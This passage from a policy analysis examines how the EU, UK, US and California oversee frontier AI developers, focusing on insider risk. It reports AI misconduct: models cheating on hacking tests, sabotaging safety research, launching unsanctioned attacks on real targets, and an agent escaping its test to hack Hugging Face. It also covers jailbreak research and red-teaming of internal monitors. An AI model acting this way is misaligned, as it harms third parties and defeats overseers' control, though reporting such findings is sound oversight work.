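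The provider of a model with systemic risk can also offer commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies settle investigations by promising to change their behaviour, without a formal finding that they broke the law. A developer might commit, for example, to require two people's approval for every copy of the weights. The Commission can reopen closed proceedings to impose a fine if the company breaks its commitments or if the decision to close them rested on misleading information. Christoph warns that if the first dialogues produce only vague assurances, other providers will conclude that the Office is reluctant to confront them.

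### Urgent measures and the right to be heard

The Implementing Regulation also lets the Commission act faster by ordering interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings for a fine. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of a breach, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to one.

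CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, argued in its response to the draft that the Commission was giving itself a power it didn't have, but the Commission kept the power. The association said that the AI Act and EU market surveillance law allow interim measures only against AI systems, and that an implementing regulation can't go beyond the law it implements.

The objection has some force, because the Act asked the Commission for detailed arrangements on evaluations and fines, and an order that stops a release goes beyond that. In the Commission's favour, Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model's availability, so such an order may differ mainly in speed. If the Commission blocked a major release this way, the company would very likely challenge it in court.

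Fines follow a slower procedure. Once the Commission has sent its preliminary findings, the company has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It can request an extension if it gives good reasons. The draft had allowed a minimum of 14 days, according to the law firm CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). CCIA Europe had asked for at least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases.

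The 21 days apply only to findings that may lead to a fine. For other decisions, providers rely on Article 94 of the Act, which applies procedural rights from market surveillance law and lets officials skip the hearing when a case is too urgent for one.

The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct ended. A request for information or for access to a model restarts that period, though the total normally cannot exceed ten years. This could matter for misconduct inside a company, which may take years to be discovered.

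### The objection about trade secrets

CCIA Europe mainly objected to the breadth of access. It wanted API access to be preferred and deeper access to be a last resort, because weights and source code are among a developer's most sensitive secrets. It argued that employee-level access went far beyond similar EU rules and would set "a dangerous precedent".

The Commission kept the phrase about employees, but companies have several protections:

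- Officials may request only data that is strictly necessary, and must secure it and delete it when they no longer need it. The same rules bind outside experts.
- Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess the expert's security arrangements.
- Experts are under the duty of professional secrecy that EU officials have.
- If the Commission's case file contains another company's secrets, only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the unredacted documents, and they may not pass them on to the company that hired them.

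CCIA Europe said the last of these protections was too weak in the draft, partly because it gave a company only one week to object before the Commission disclosed information the company considered confidential. The final text keeps the one-week limit.

These rules deal reasonably well with the fear that a competitor will learn a secret, but less well with theft. Every extra copy of the weights could be stolen, and every outside expert with access is in effect another insider, so an evaluation meant to reduce insider risk could add to it. The sensible answer is to test the weights on the developer's own machines. The Regulation permits this, because the Commission sets the conditions of access, but doesn't require it.

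CCIA Europe made a similar argument about logging. It pointed out that Article 55 requires good cybersecurity, that companies need logs to provide it, and that switching them off could also break other laws. It suggested controlled testing environments that keep the logs but protect the testers' confidentiality. If someone stole an evaluator's password while logging was off, the company might never notice the intruder. The Commission could reduce this danger by keeping its own log, but the Regulation doesn't require it to.

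### Premises, staff and records

Article 92 concerns the model, and neither it nor the Implementing Regulation contains any provision on entering a building, interviewing an engineer or searching an executive's messages.

The Digital Services Act is much broader in this respect. Article 69, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, lets the Commission inspect the premises of very large platforms and search engines. Officials can examine and copy records, seal rooms, and demand explanations of how the company's algorithms and IT systems work. They can also question any representative or member of staff and record the answers, according to a recital on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The Commission has similar powers over the largest digital "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, according to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *What to expect during dawn raids under the DMA* (2024).

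The AI Act's inspection powers apply to AI systems. A system is the finished product, such as the ChatGPT app, while the model is the part that generates the answers. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The regulation also covers AI in very large platforms, such as Grok in X. The new powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

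For these systems, Article 75a gives the Office the powers of a national market surveillance authority under *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), which include unannounced inspections and entry to business premises. While the Omnibus was under negotiation, Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* compared the proposed inspections to those in competition law. If a company obstructs the officials, national authorities must help them, with the police if necessary. Some countries require a judge's approval first.

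| | AI Act, Article 92 | AI Act, Article 75a | Digital Services Act, Article 69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | General-purpose models | Systems built on the provider's own model, and AI in very large platforms | Very large platforms and search engines |
| Entering premises | No | Yes, within the EU | Yes |
| Questioning staff during an inspection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copying records on site | No | Yes | Yes |
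| Technical access | Up to the weights and employee-level access | Access to the system, with explanations | Access to IT systems and algorithms, with explanations |

The AI Office could inspect OpenAI's Dublin office to check whether ChatGPT complies with the rules for AI systems. It could not simply use the visit to investigate who had copied the weights, because officials must state the subject and purpose of an inspection, and the cybersecurity duty in Article 55 applies to the model rather than to ChatGPT. But officials may use what they find for the purposes of the AI Act as a whole. A document about poor security found during the ChatGPT inspection could presumably support a later request about the model.

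Another limit is that inspectors may enter only premises in the EU, which would include Mistral AI's headquarters in Paris but not the Californian offices where OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their work. Article 75a also mentions remote inspections but does not define them. An inspector in Dublin might ask staff there to open files stored in California, but nobody has yet tested under the AI Act whether the company would have to agree.

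The Office can also order a company to preserve data and documents relating to a system, but Articles 91 to 93 contain no equivalent power for models. This gap matters because logs can disappear long before officials ask for them.

The Commission's safest way to obtain logs of what employees did with a model is to request them under Article 91. But the company would extract the records itself, so officials would have to trust that they were complete.

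The Commission could make a more ambitious argument under Article 92. It may evaluate a model to check compliance, including on cybersecurity, and may request access to the infrastructure that hosts the model. An evaluator with that access could perhaps examine the original logs. A company would reply that the law allows tests of its model, not an investigation of its staff. The Commission's case is stronger when it wants to check whether the logging works than when it wants to find out what a particular employee, or the chief executive, did.

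### No known evaluation so far

No formal evaluation under Article 92 was publicly known by early December 2026. The Commission doesn't have to announce evaluations, so it could have begun one quietly. That is unlikely, because the Office was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic about loss of control in the autumn and would normally read their answers before demanding access.

In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the Office also sought experts' input on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk, presumably tests carried out inside a developer's own environment. Such tests would suit employee-level access well, but they would require more technical staff than the Office can easily spare.

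### Scope, access, findings and consequences

The Commission sets the scope of an evaluation, but it has to name a model. This works less well for a project that only a few people inside the company have heard of than for a widely known product. An inspector who could walk around and talk to engineers would have a better chance of hearing about such a project.

Once the Commission has named the model, it can have more technical access than a bank examiner but much less access to people. An evaluator may be able to change the model's internal state during a test but have no right to ask the company's engineers who else uses it. The engineers who set up the evaluator's account also work for the company's executives, which is a much larger problem if the suspect is the chief executive than if it is a junior employee.

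The results go to the Commission, which doesn't have to publish them. As with information requests, it also doesn't have to send its conclusions to the company's board. The company has a right to see the case file only after it receives preliminary findings.

A bad evaluation result can lead to mitigation measures, binding commitments, removal from the European market or a fine. Like information requests, these apply to the company rather than to individuals, so the Commission could make a developer restrict access to its weights but could not dismiss an administrator who had abused that access.

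## Testing by agreement in the United Kingdom and the United States

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test frontier models with the developers' consent. Neither body has a power like the one in Article 92 of the EU AI Act, so a company that refuses a test breaks no law. Even so, the British institute has tested dozens of models, some before release.

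### From Bletchley Park to two institutes

The arrangement dates from Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. A group of governments and companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, agreed there that governments should help test the most capable models before and after release. The commitment wasn't legally binding and didn't specify how much access government testers would get.

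Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, the same month. According to the institute's progress reports, by February 2024 it had taken on 23 researchers and begun testing models before release. By May it had more than 30 technical researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco, close to the companies whose models it wanted to test.

The Biden administration created an American counterpart inside the Commerce Department in 2023. An executive order that year also required developers to share safety test results with the government (CGTN, 2026). The requirement covered tests that the companies ran themselves, and the order gave officials no right to test a model. President Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

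In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed memorandums of understanding that promised the US institute access to new models before and after their public release, according to Communications of the ACM's *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government*. A memorandum of understanding records what two parties intend to do, and usually neither can enforce it in court. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests and did not include every frontier developer.

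### The joint tests of late 2024

The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them. They published their first joint pre-deployment test, of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 19 November 2024. A second, of OpenAI's o1, followed on 18 December.

Both companies gave the institutes access to their models before public release. The institutes asked each model questions, gave it longer tasks to carry out as an agent, and had experts test it by hand. They measured its abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development. They also tested Claude's safeguards by trying to get it to answer requests it should refuse. The institutes called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

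The institutes published their results on the upgraded Claude four weeks after Anthropic released it, and their results on o1 about two weeks after OpenAI released it. The companies could use the findings when deciding whether to release the models, but the public could read them only afterwards. If the testers had found something alarming, they could have told the company and their own ministers, but they had no power to delay the release.

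### New names and narrower aims

Both bodies dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February, and its review of the year describes a "clearer, more focused remit". NIST, the standards agency that houses the American institute, says that body was re-established in June.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes CAISI's mandate as reoriented around national security. According to Reuters' *What we know about US stress tests*, CAISI concentrates on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks on American infrastructure and help for adversaries seeking chemical or biological weapons.

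The new focus matters for insider risk because it determines which attackers the testers consider. They mostly test what a criminal or a hostile state could do with the model. They pay much less attention to an employee who already has access to the model and could use the same abilities, often with fewer safeguards.

### Measuring what a model can do

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the two kinds of test that Britain's AI Security Institute used to measure the model's ability.

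In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The institute gave each model five attempts at the harder challenges, with up to 50 million tokens (fragments of text that the model reads or writes) per attempt. No model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

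Each challenge tests one skill, whereas a real attack needs dozens of steps in the right order. The institute therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover. It estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. However, it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial ones.

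The institute limits its conclusions because its simulated networks had no defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The results show that Mythos Preview could attack a small, weakly defended company once it had a way into the network, but not that it could break into a well-defended organization such as a bank.

A month later, Anthropic gave the institute a version of the model saved later in its development. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. On expert-level challenges, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, which puts the full set at 95 challenges at four difficulty levels.

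The jump between two checkpoints of one model is a problem for anyone who relies on a single test before release. Developers keep improving models, and their own staff can normally use a new checkpoint first, so a test in April may understate what an employee can do with the same model in May. The institute learned about the newer checkpoint only because Anthropic chose to share it.

The tests also quickly become too easy. In February 2026, the institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete, measured by how long a human expert would take, was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded that trend. Only six tasks in the set would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even though the institute had capped it at 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable with older models. The institute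 is now building harder simulations with active defenders. If a law had specified the tests, the supervisor would have had to ask the legislature for new ones.

### Testing the company's safeguards

The British institute also tests the safeguards companies put around their models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 reviewed two years of this work. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, safeguards were improving, but those of every system the institute tested could still be bypassed in some way. The time its testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way past a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models. In February 2026, the institute described Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces such jailbreaks even against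 the best-defended systems.

Several hours of expert work is a real obstacle for a casual user, much less of one for a determined group, and may be none for an employee. Developers keep versions of their models with few or no refusals for research and testing, and anyone authorised to use one doesn't need a jailbreak.

Developers have given the institutes unusually deep access for safeguard testing. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes voluntary work in 2025 in which Anthropic and OpenAI gave both the British and the American institute access to their systems. Anthropic reported sharing safeguard prototypes, unprotected versions of its system, and the scores its filters gave to requests as the testers worked. OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and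 that the company had fixed them within one business day.

The work that comes closest to insider risk tests the monitors that companies use to watch their own AI agents. Developers increasingly let these agents write code and run experiments on internal systems, and they use other software, often another AI model, to watch for dangerous behaviour. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute published early lessons from its Control Red Team's staged attacks on the internal monitors of frontier companies. The team staged the attacks to find out what the monitors would miss.

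These monitors look for agents that misbehave on their own. But an employee who wants to steal data or plant a back door may well tell an agent to do it, and the agent's actions could look much the same. A monitor that catches sabotage by an agent therefore has some chance of catching sabotage by the person who instructed it. This protection fails if that person can also switch the monitor off, and a test of how well the monitor detects bad behaviour doesn't establish who can do that.

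The institute has also studied how models behave when nobody tells them to do harm. In April 2026 it reported on whether models would sabotage AI safety research. In July it reported that models had cheated in all of its own tests of hacking ability, which makes the test results less reliable as well as being a problem with the models' behavior. In September it found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

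| Kind of test | What it examines | What it could reveal about people inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges and simulated attacks | The model's abilities | How much damage someone with an unreleased model could do |
| Jailbreak attempts | The company's safeguards against users | Little, if staff can use a version without those safeguards |
| Tests for sabotage and unsanctioned attacks | The model's own conduct | Little, because no human gives the harmful order |
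| Attacks on internal monitors | The company's monitoring of its agents | Whether the company would notice an employee misusing an agent |

Testing can cause harm. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reported that in July 2026, during a hacking test by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs. Most of those actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the rest from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had both models in configurations that customers could not buy. That access is good evidence of how much the companies trust the institute, and of how much trouble a government tester can cause if its containment fails. In October the institute described the security changes it had made since the incident.

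### No British law behind the institute

Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. When the government had problems with access in September 2026, it still had no law requiring developers to submit models to the institute.

The government then chose a narrower measure. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, planned amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would tighten the duty of companies running critical national infrastructure to report AI-related security breaches. That duty would apply, for example, to an electricity company that suffers an attack. It would not give the institute a right to test OpenAI's next model or require OpenAI to report that an engineer had misused a model.

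Narayan also planned to warn the developers that they must strengthen their security and could not be left to regulate themselves. On 12 October, the day of his speech, the institute published the technical practices it thinks frontier companies most urgently need, which, without a law, it can only recommend. It also described how it would work with industry to develop them.

Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly the institute's chief scientist, told the Guardian that week that he thinks the companies' security is too weak to keep a hostile state from taking their models. Irving had worked with these companies for years, so his opinion deserves to be taken seriously. But a formal security examination would have produced a finding about a particular company on a particular date, with a deadline for fixing the problem.

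### CAISI gains companies and loses directors

On 5 May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to their models. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their older agreements to fit President Trump's AI Action Plan, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026). Five of the most important American developers had now agreed to testing. The main cause was Mythos Preview. Its hacking abilities had alarmed officials who had previously shown little interest in checking models before release.

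The Commerce Department later removed the announcement about the three new companies from its website, and the link led to an error message, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*, which relays a Reuters report. Nothing suggests that the agreements ended, but the public no longer had an official account of what the companies had promised.

CAISI's leadership was just as unsettled. Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, lost the post of director in April, four days after starting. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the director of NIST took over temporarily. In August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, described these events in a letter to the Commerce Secretary and asked for an explanation of the departures, the missing web page and reports that the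 White House had blocked CAISI from publishing its assessments (Khanna, 2026).

In June, The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. On 30 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials about the reported pause. In the letter, published in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he asked them to let CAISI publish its research as far as possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and pointed to CAISI's work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

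Despite the pause, CAISI and the British institute published a joint assessment in July of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that it trailed the leading closed American models in hacking, and that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. Moonshot had released the model's weights, so the institutes could test it without asking the company. An American developer that keeps its weights private can be more confident that nobody will test its model without its consent.

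### Executive Order 14409

The order behind the pause was Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack and a voluntary framework for examining the most capable models before release.

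After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and code-breaking, decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order mentions NIST only as a body to consult and does not name CAISI, although CAISI had the agreements with the companies and two years' experience testing their models.

A participating developer can ask the government whether a model in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure and want to find their own weaknesses first. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The order states that none of this authorises a mandatory licence or any other compulsory approval for new models.

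The 30 days are counted back from the date a developer gives outsiders access to a model. If a developer kept a model for its own staff, there would be no such date, and the order gives the government no other point at which to ask for access. The European rules have a similar weakness, since the Model Report is due only by the time a model reaches the market.

The order mentions insider risk only on the government's side. It makes federal access to a model subject to appropriate protection against insiders, along with confidentiality and cybersecurity requirements. This is sensible because any official with access could leak or misuse the model. The order contains no corresponding requirement for the developer's own employees.

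The Congressional Research Service says the voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, officials define the covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that federal systems holding sensitive details about models could become a target for attackers.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outsider with technical expertise can catch a mistake. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, carry out the assessments, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres do not depend on money from the developers. This would add time and cost, but it would give someone outside the NSA a reason to check the agency's work.

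### The tests that nobody may read

The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline, a White House official told Reuters two days later. The official did not explain how the government would report results or what it would measure, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). Days earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed the break-ins by their agents. The White House invited Anthropic to a meeting about the tests, and reportedly invited OpenAI and Google as well.

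*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. However, the review applies only to closed models, whose developers do not release the weights, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). This is the right group to cover for insider theft, since nobody needs to steal weights that anyone can download.

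By September, a coalition from the left and the right was calling for the framework to be published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large companies had seen it, while developers of open-source models had mostly been left out. CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released it.

It is reasonable to keep hacking tests secret, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to hide its abilities, and a criminal can learn what to look for. It is harder to see why the government must also hide who receives the results, or what happens when a model crosses the threshold. Without that information, outsiders can't judge whether the framework would address how a company controls its own staff.

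### Consent under pressure

American developers are less free to refuse than the word "voluntary" suggests. Gold reports in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that in June 2026 the administration placed an export control order on Anthropic, and the company pulled its most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, and breaking them is a crime.

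About two weeks later, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners, and OpenAI agreed. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI's executives pointed out that the voluntary process promised in the executive order did not exist yet. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* commented that working with the government on a launch "doesn’t seem all that voluntary".

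The government later extended its role to the lists of companies that get early access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports that the White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

The United States can act quickly on a worrying test result. It does so by informal request, backed by the possibility of an order under a law written for other purposes. A developer can't read the criteria in advance and has no published finding to contest, whereas a bank that disagrees with its supervisor at least receives a written report.

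These restrictions reduce the danger from outside users but not from insiders. When the government keeps a model from the public, the developer's staff are among the few people who can use it, and for longer.

### Washington asks to go first

In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their latest models to the British institute until the US government had tested them. Koopman (2026) reported in *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*, for the newspaper City AM, that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the government wanted to be sure the systems were secure before companies shared them with allies, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model".

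Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the institute. The company said that access was at first limited to American organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had not received the model, but said it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release and still had strong relationships with every frontier developer.

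Reports differ on what the request covered. Kelly (2026), relaying Politico's account in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, links it to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies launched on 22 September. Kelly treats Mythos 5.1 as a separate, earlier case. Butcher describes an order to stop sharing models and says it led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. Most accounts call it a request, and no published document shows that the companies were legally required to comply.

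Weeks later, on 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision and that developers could again share unreleased models with the British institute. Reuters relayed the report in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), published in The Straits Times, but the companies and the White House had not yet responded to its questions. According to Butcher, Narayan had lobbied privately for the change.

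The episode shows that a tester that relies on a company's consent may also need the consent of others. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with the British institute for years without falling out with it. A third party with more influence over them asked them to stop, and Britain's only remedy was diplomacy. It worked this time, while the two governments otherwise disagreed about AI regulation.

A British law requiring access to models before release would have given Anthropic a reason to refuse the American request, or at least a conflict of duties to raise with Washington. But the law might not have been enough, because the United States could have responded with an export control order, which Anthropic, as a California company, would probably have obeyed. Britain's strongest threat would have been to keep the model off the British market. The European Commission could face the same conflict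 if it ever demands a model that Washington wants to withhold.

### Are these tests supervision?

The British and American institutes are not supervisors by the definition used for banks. They choose their tests, but the developer decides which model and version they receive, when, and for how long. If a test reveals a problem, the institute can inform the company, its own government and sometimes the public, but it can't order a correction or punish the company for ignoring its advice.

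Voluntary testing also favors the companies and questions that cause the least trouble. A developer has good reason to agree to a free, expert search for holes in its safeguards, but it gains nothing from letting a government look into a project that its leaders want to hide. A refusal may also go unnoticed, because no law requires a company to disclose that it has withheld a model from testing.

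Defenders of the institutes can point to the record of Britain's AI Security Institute, which had evaluated over 30 advanced models by December 2025, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its staff have worked with unprotected versions of models, attacked the companies' internal monitors and found faults that the companies then fixed. The European Commission has a legal right to most of this access but had not publicly used it by early December 2026.

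The more lasting gain from voluntary testing may be the institutes' expertise. Writing a good test of a model's hacking ability takes specialists, computing power and practice with unreleased models, and the institutes had all three before any legislature had decided what to require of developers. Their work also weakens the objection that AI lacks standards for examiners to apply. If Parliament gave the British institute legal powers, the institute could use them much sooner than a new agency could.

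This seems right to me as a defence of the institutes and wrong as an argument against a law.

A supervisor can have both deep access and legal powers, as bank examiners do. Companies might share less with an institute that could fine them, and that would be a real loss. But if a company is candid only when it faces no consequences, its candour offers little protection against its own leaders.

The agreements also depend heavily on a few people. According to Koopman, several staff at the British institute have reportedly been signed off work with stress, and CAISI had three leaders between April and August 2026. A company can outlast a weak testing body by delaying, or it may find that nobody is available to test its next model.

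### Scope, access, findings and consequences

The AI Security Institute designs its own tests, but the developer decides which models they cover. The work on safeguards and internal monitors shows that access can be very deep, but the developer can end it at any time. The institute has no right to interview the developer's employees or read internal records.

The UK's AI Security Institute has mainly shared its findings within government and with the companies, though it now publishes a good deal. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, the findings help companies decide whether and how to release a model. No rule requires a company to pass the findings to its board. If a company ignores them, the institute can publish a critical report, but this could jeopardize the institute's future access.

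The institute's most useful contribution on insider risk is its testing of monitors, because a company that wants to catch a dishonest engineer will welcome the help. It can do much less about a chief executive, who can leave a private project off the list of models the institute receives.

CAISI can do only what the developer agrees to, and the administration's focus on national security narrows its work further. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director decides which models deserve the closest attention based on their hacking ability. A model with modest hacking skills might never qualify, even if an executive used it to manipulate or spy on people.

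Testers have access to models before and after release, and in 2025 that access extended to safeguards. The findings go to the company and the government, and the public may see some of them. But according to Budd's letter, the NSA's director decides when to share classified assessments, even with developers.

CAISI can't impose consequences itself. The White House can, through pressure and export controls. It has used both to restrict who outside a company may use a model, but it has not publicly used either to change who inside a company may use one. An executive on good terms with the administration would also have less to fear from a system of informal requests than from a supervisor with fixed legal duties.

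## State laws that require developers to report

Developers can legally refuse tests by the British or American institute. But California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires the largest developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report certain incidents to a state office. Only California's law was in force in early December 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, although some duties under the Illinois law don't begin until 2028.

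### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a "frontier model", meaning a general-purpose model whose training takes more than 10^26 operations. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The count includes fine-tuning and other substantial changes, so a company can cross the threshold by improving an older model.

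The heavier duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with a huge computing budget but little revenue would not have these duties. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change these definitions.

The law deals with "catastrophic risk", which it defines narrowly. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of the following:

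- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight";
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The phrase "no meaningful human oversight" excludes much of insider and leadership risk. If an administrator guides a model step by step through an attack on a bank, a human is overseeing the model, so the attack arguably falls outside the definition, however much damage it does. The same is true if a chief executive uses a model to extort money from a rival. New York and Illinois copied the definition.

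A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework covers ten subjects, including how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company, and manages catastrophic risk from internal use. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days.

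The state does not judge the quality of these frameworks. An analysis by the California State Assembly notes that the bill sets no standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The state can penalize a company for breaking its own framework but not for promising little in it, so the company's lawyers have a reason to keep the promises vague.

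A developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer only has to give basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It can redact trade secrets and security details if it describes what it removed and keeps the full version for five years. Developers don't have to publish a transparency report for a model they never release outside the company.

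### What California learns about internal use

SB 53 separately requires a large developer to send the state's disaster agency, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Summaries are due every three months, unless the developer tells the office in writing that it has chosen another reasonable schedule. Only staff with a specific need may read the summaries, and the public can't obtain them through a records request.

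This requirement gives a government regular information about a company's unreleased models, which neither the European Model Report nor Executive Order 14409 does. But Cal OES receives only the company's own summary of an assessment it designed. The law requires a summary of "any assessment", so a company that does no assessment in a quarter arguably has nothing to send. And because the definition of catastrophic risk mostly excludes human-directed attacks, a company could in good faith omit the danger from a dishonest administrator.

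### Incidents and penalties in California

A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of these events:

- someone accesses, changes or copies model weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

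The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. On the reporting form, the developer gives the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use.

The condition of death or injury is a serious weakness. If a company catches an engineer selling its weights to a foreign government, it doesn't have to tell California unless someone is killed or injured. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, requires a report within five days. According to the California State Assembly, late amendments narrowed the definition to incidents that cause actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

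The break-ins of summer 2026 probably fell below this threshold too. When an OpenAI agent escaped its test and hacked Hugging Face, nobody reported a death, an injury or damage close to $1 billion. OpenAI would have had to report the escape only if the agent had also deceived the company in a way that raised catastrophic risk. The incident led the European Commission to send formal questions, but the law of OpenAI's home state may not have required the company to report it.

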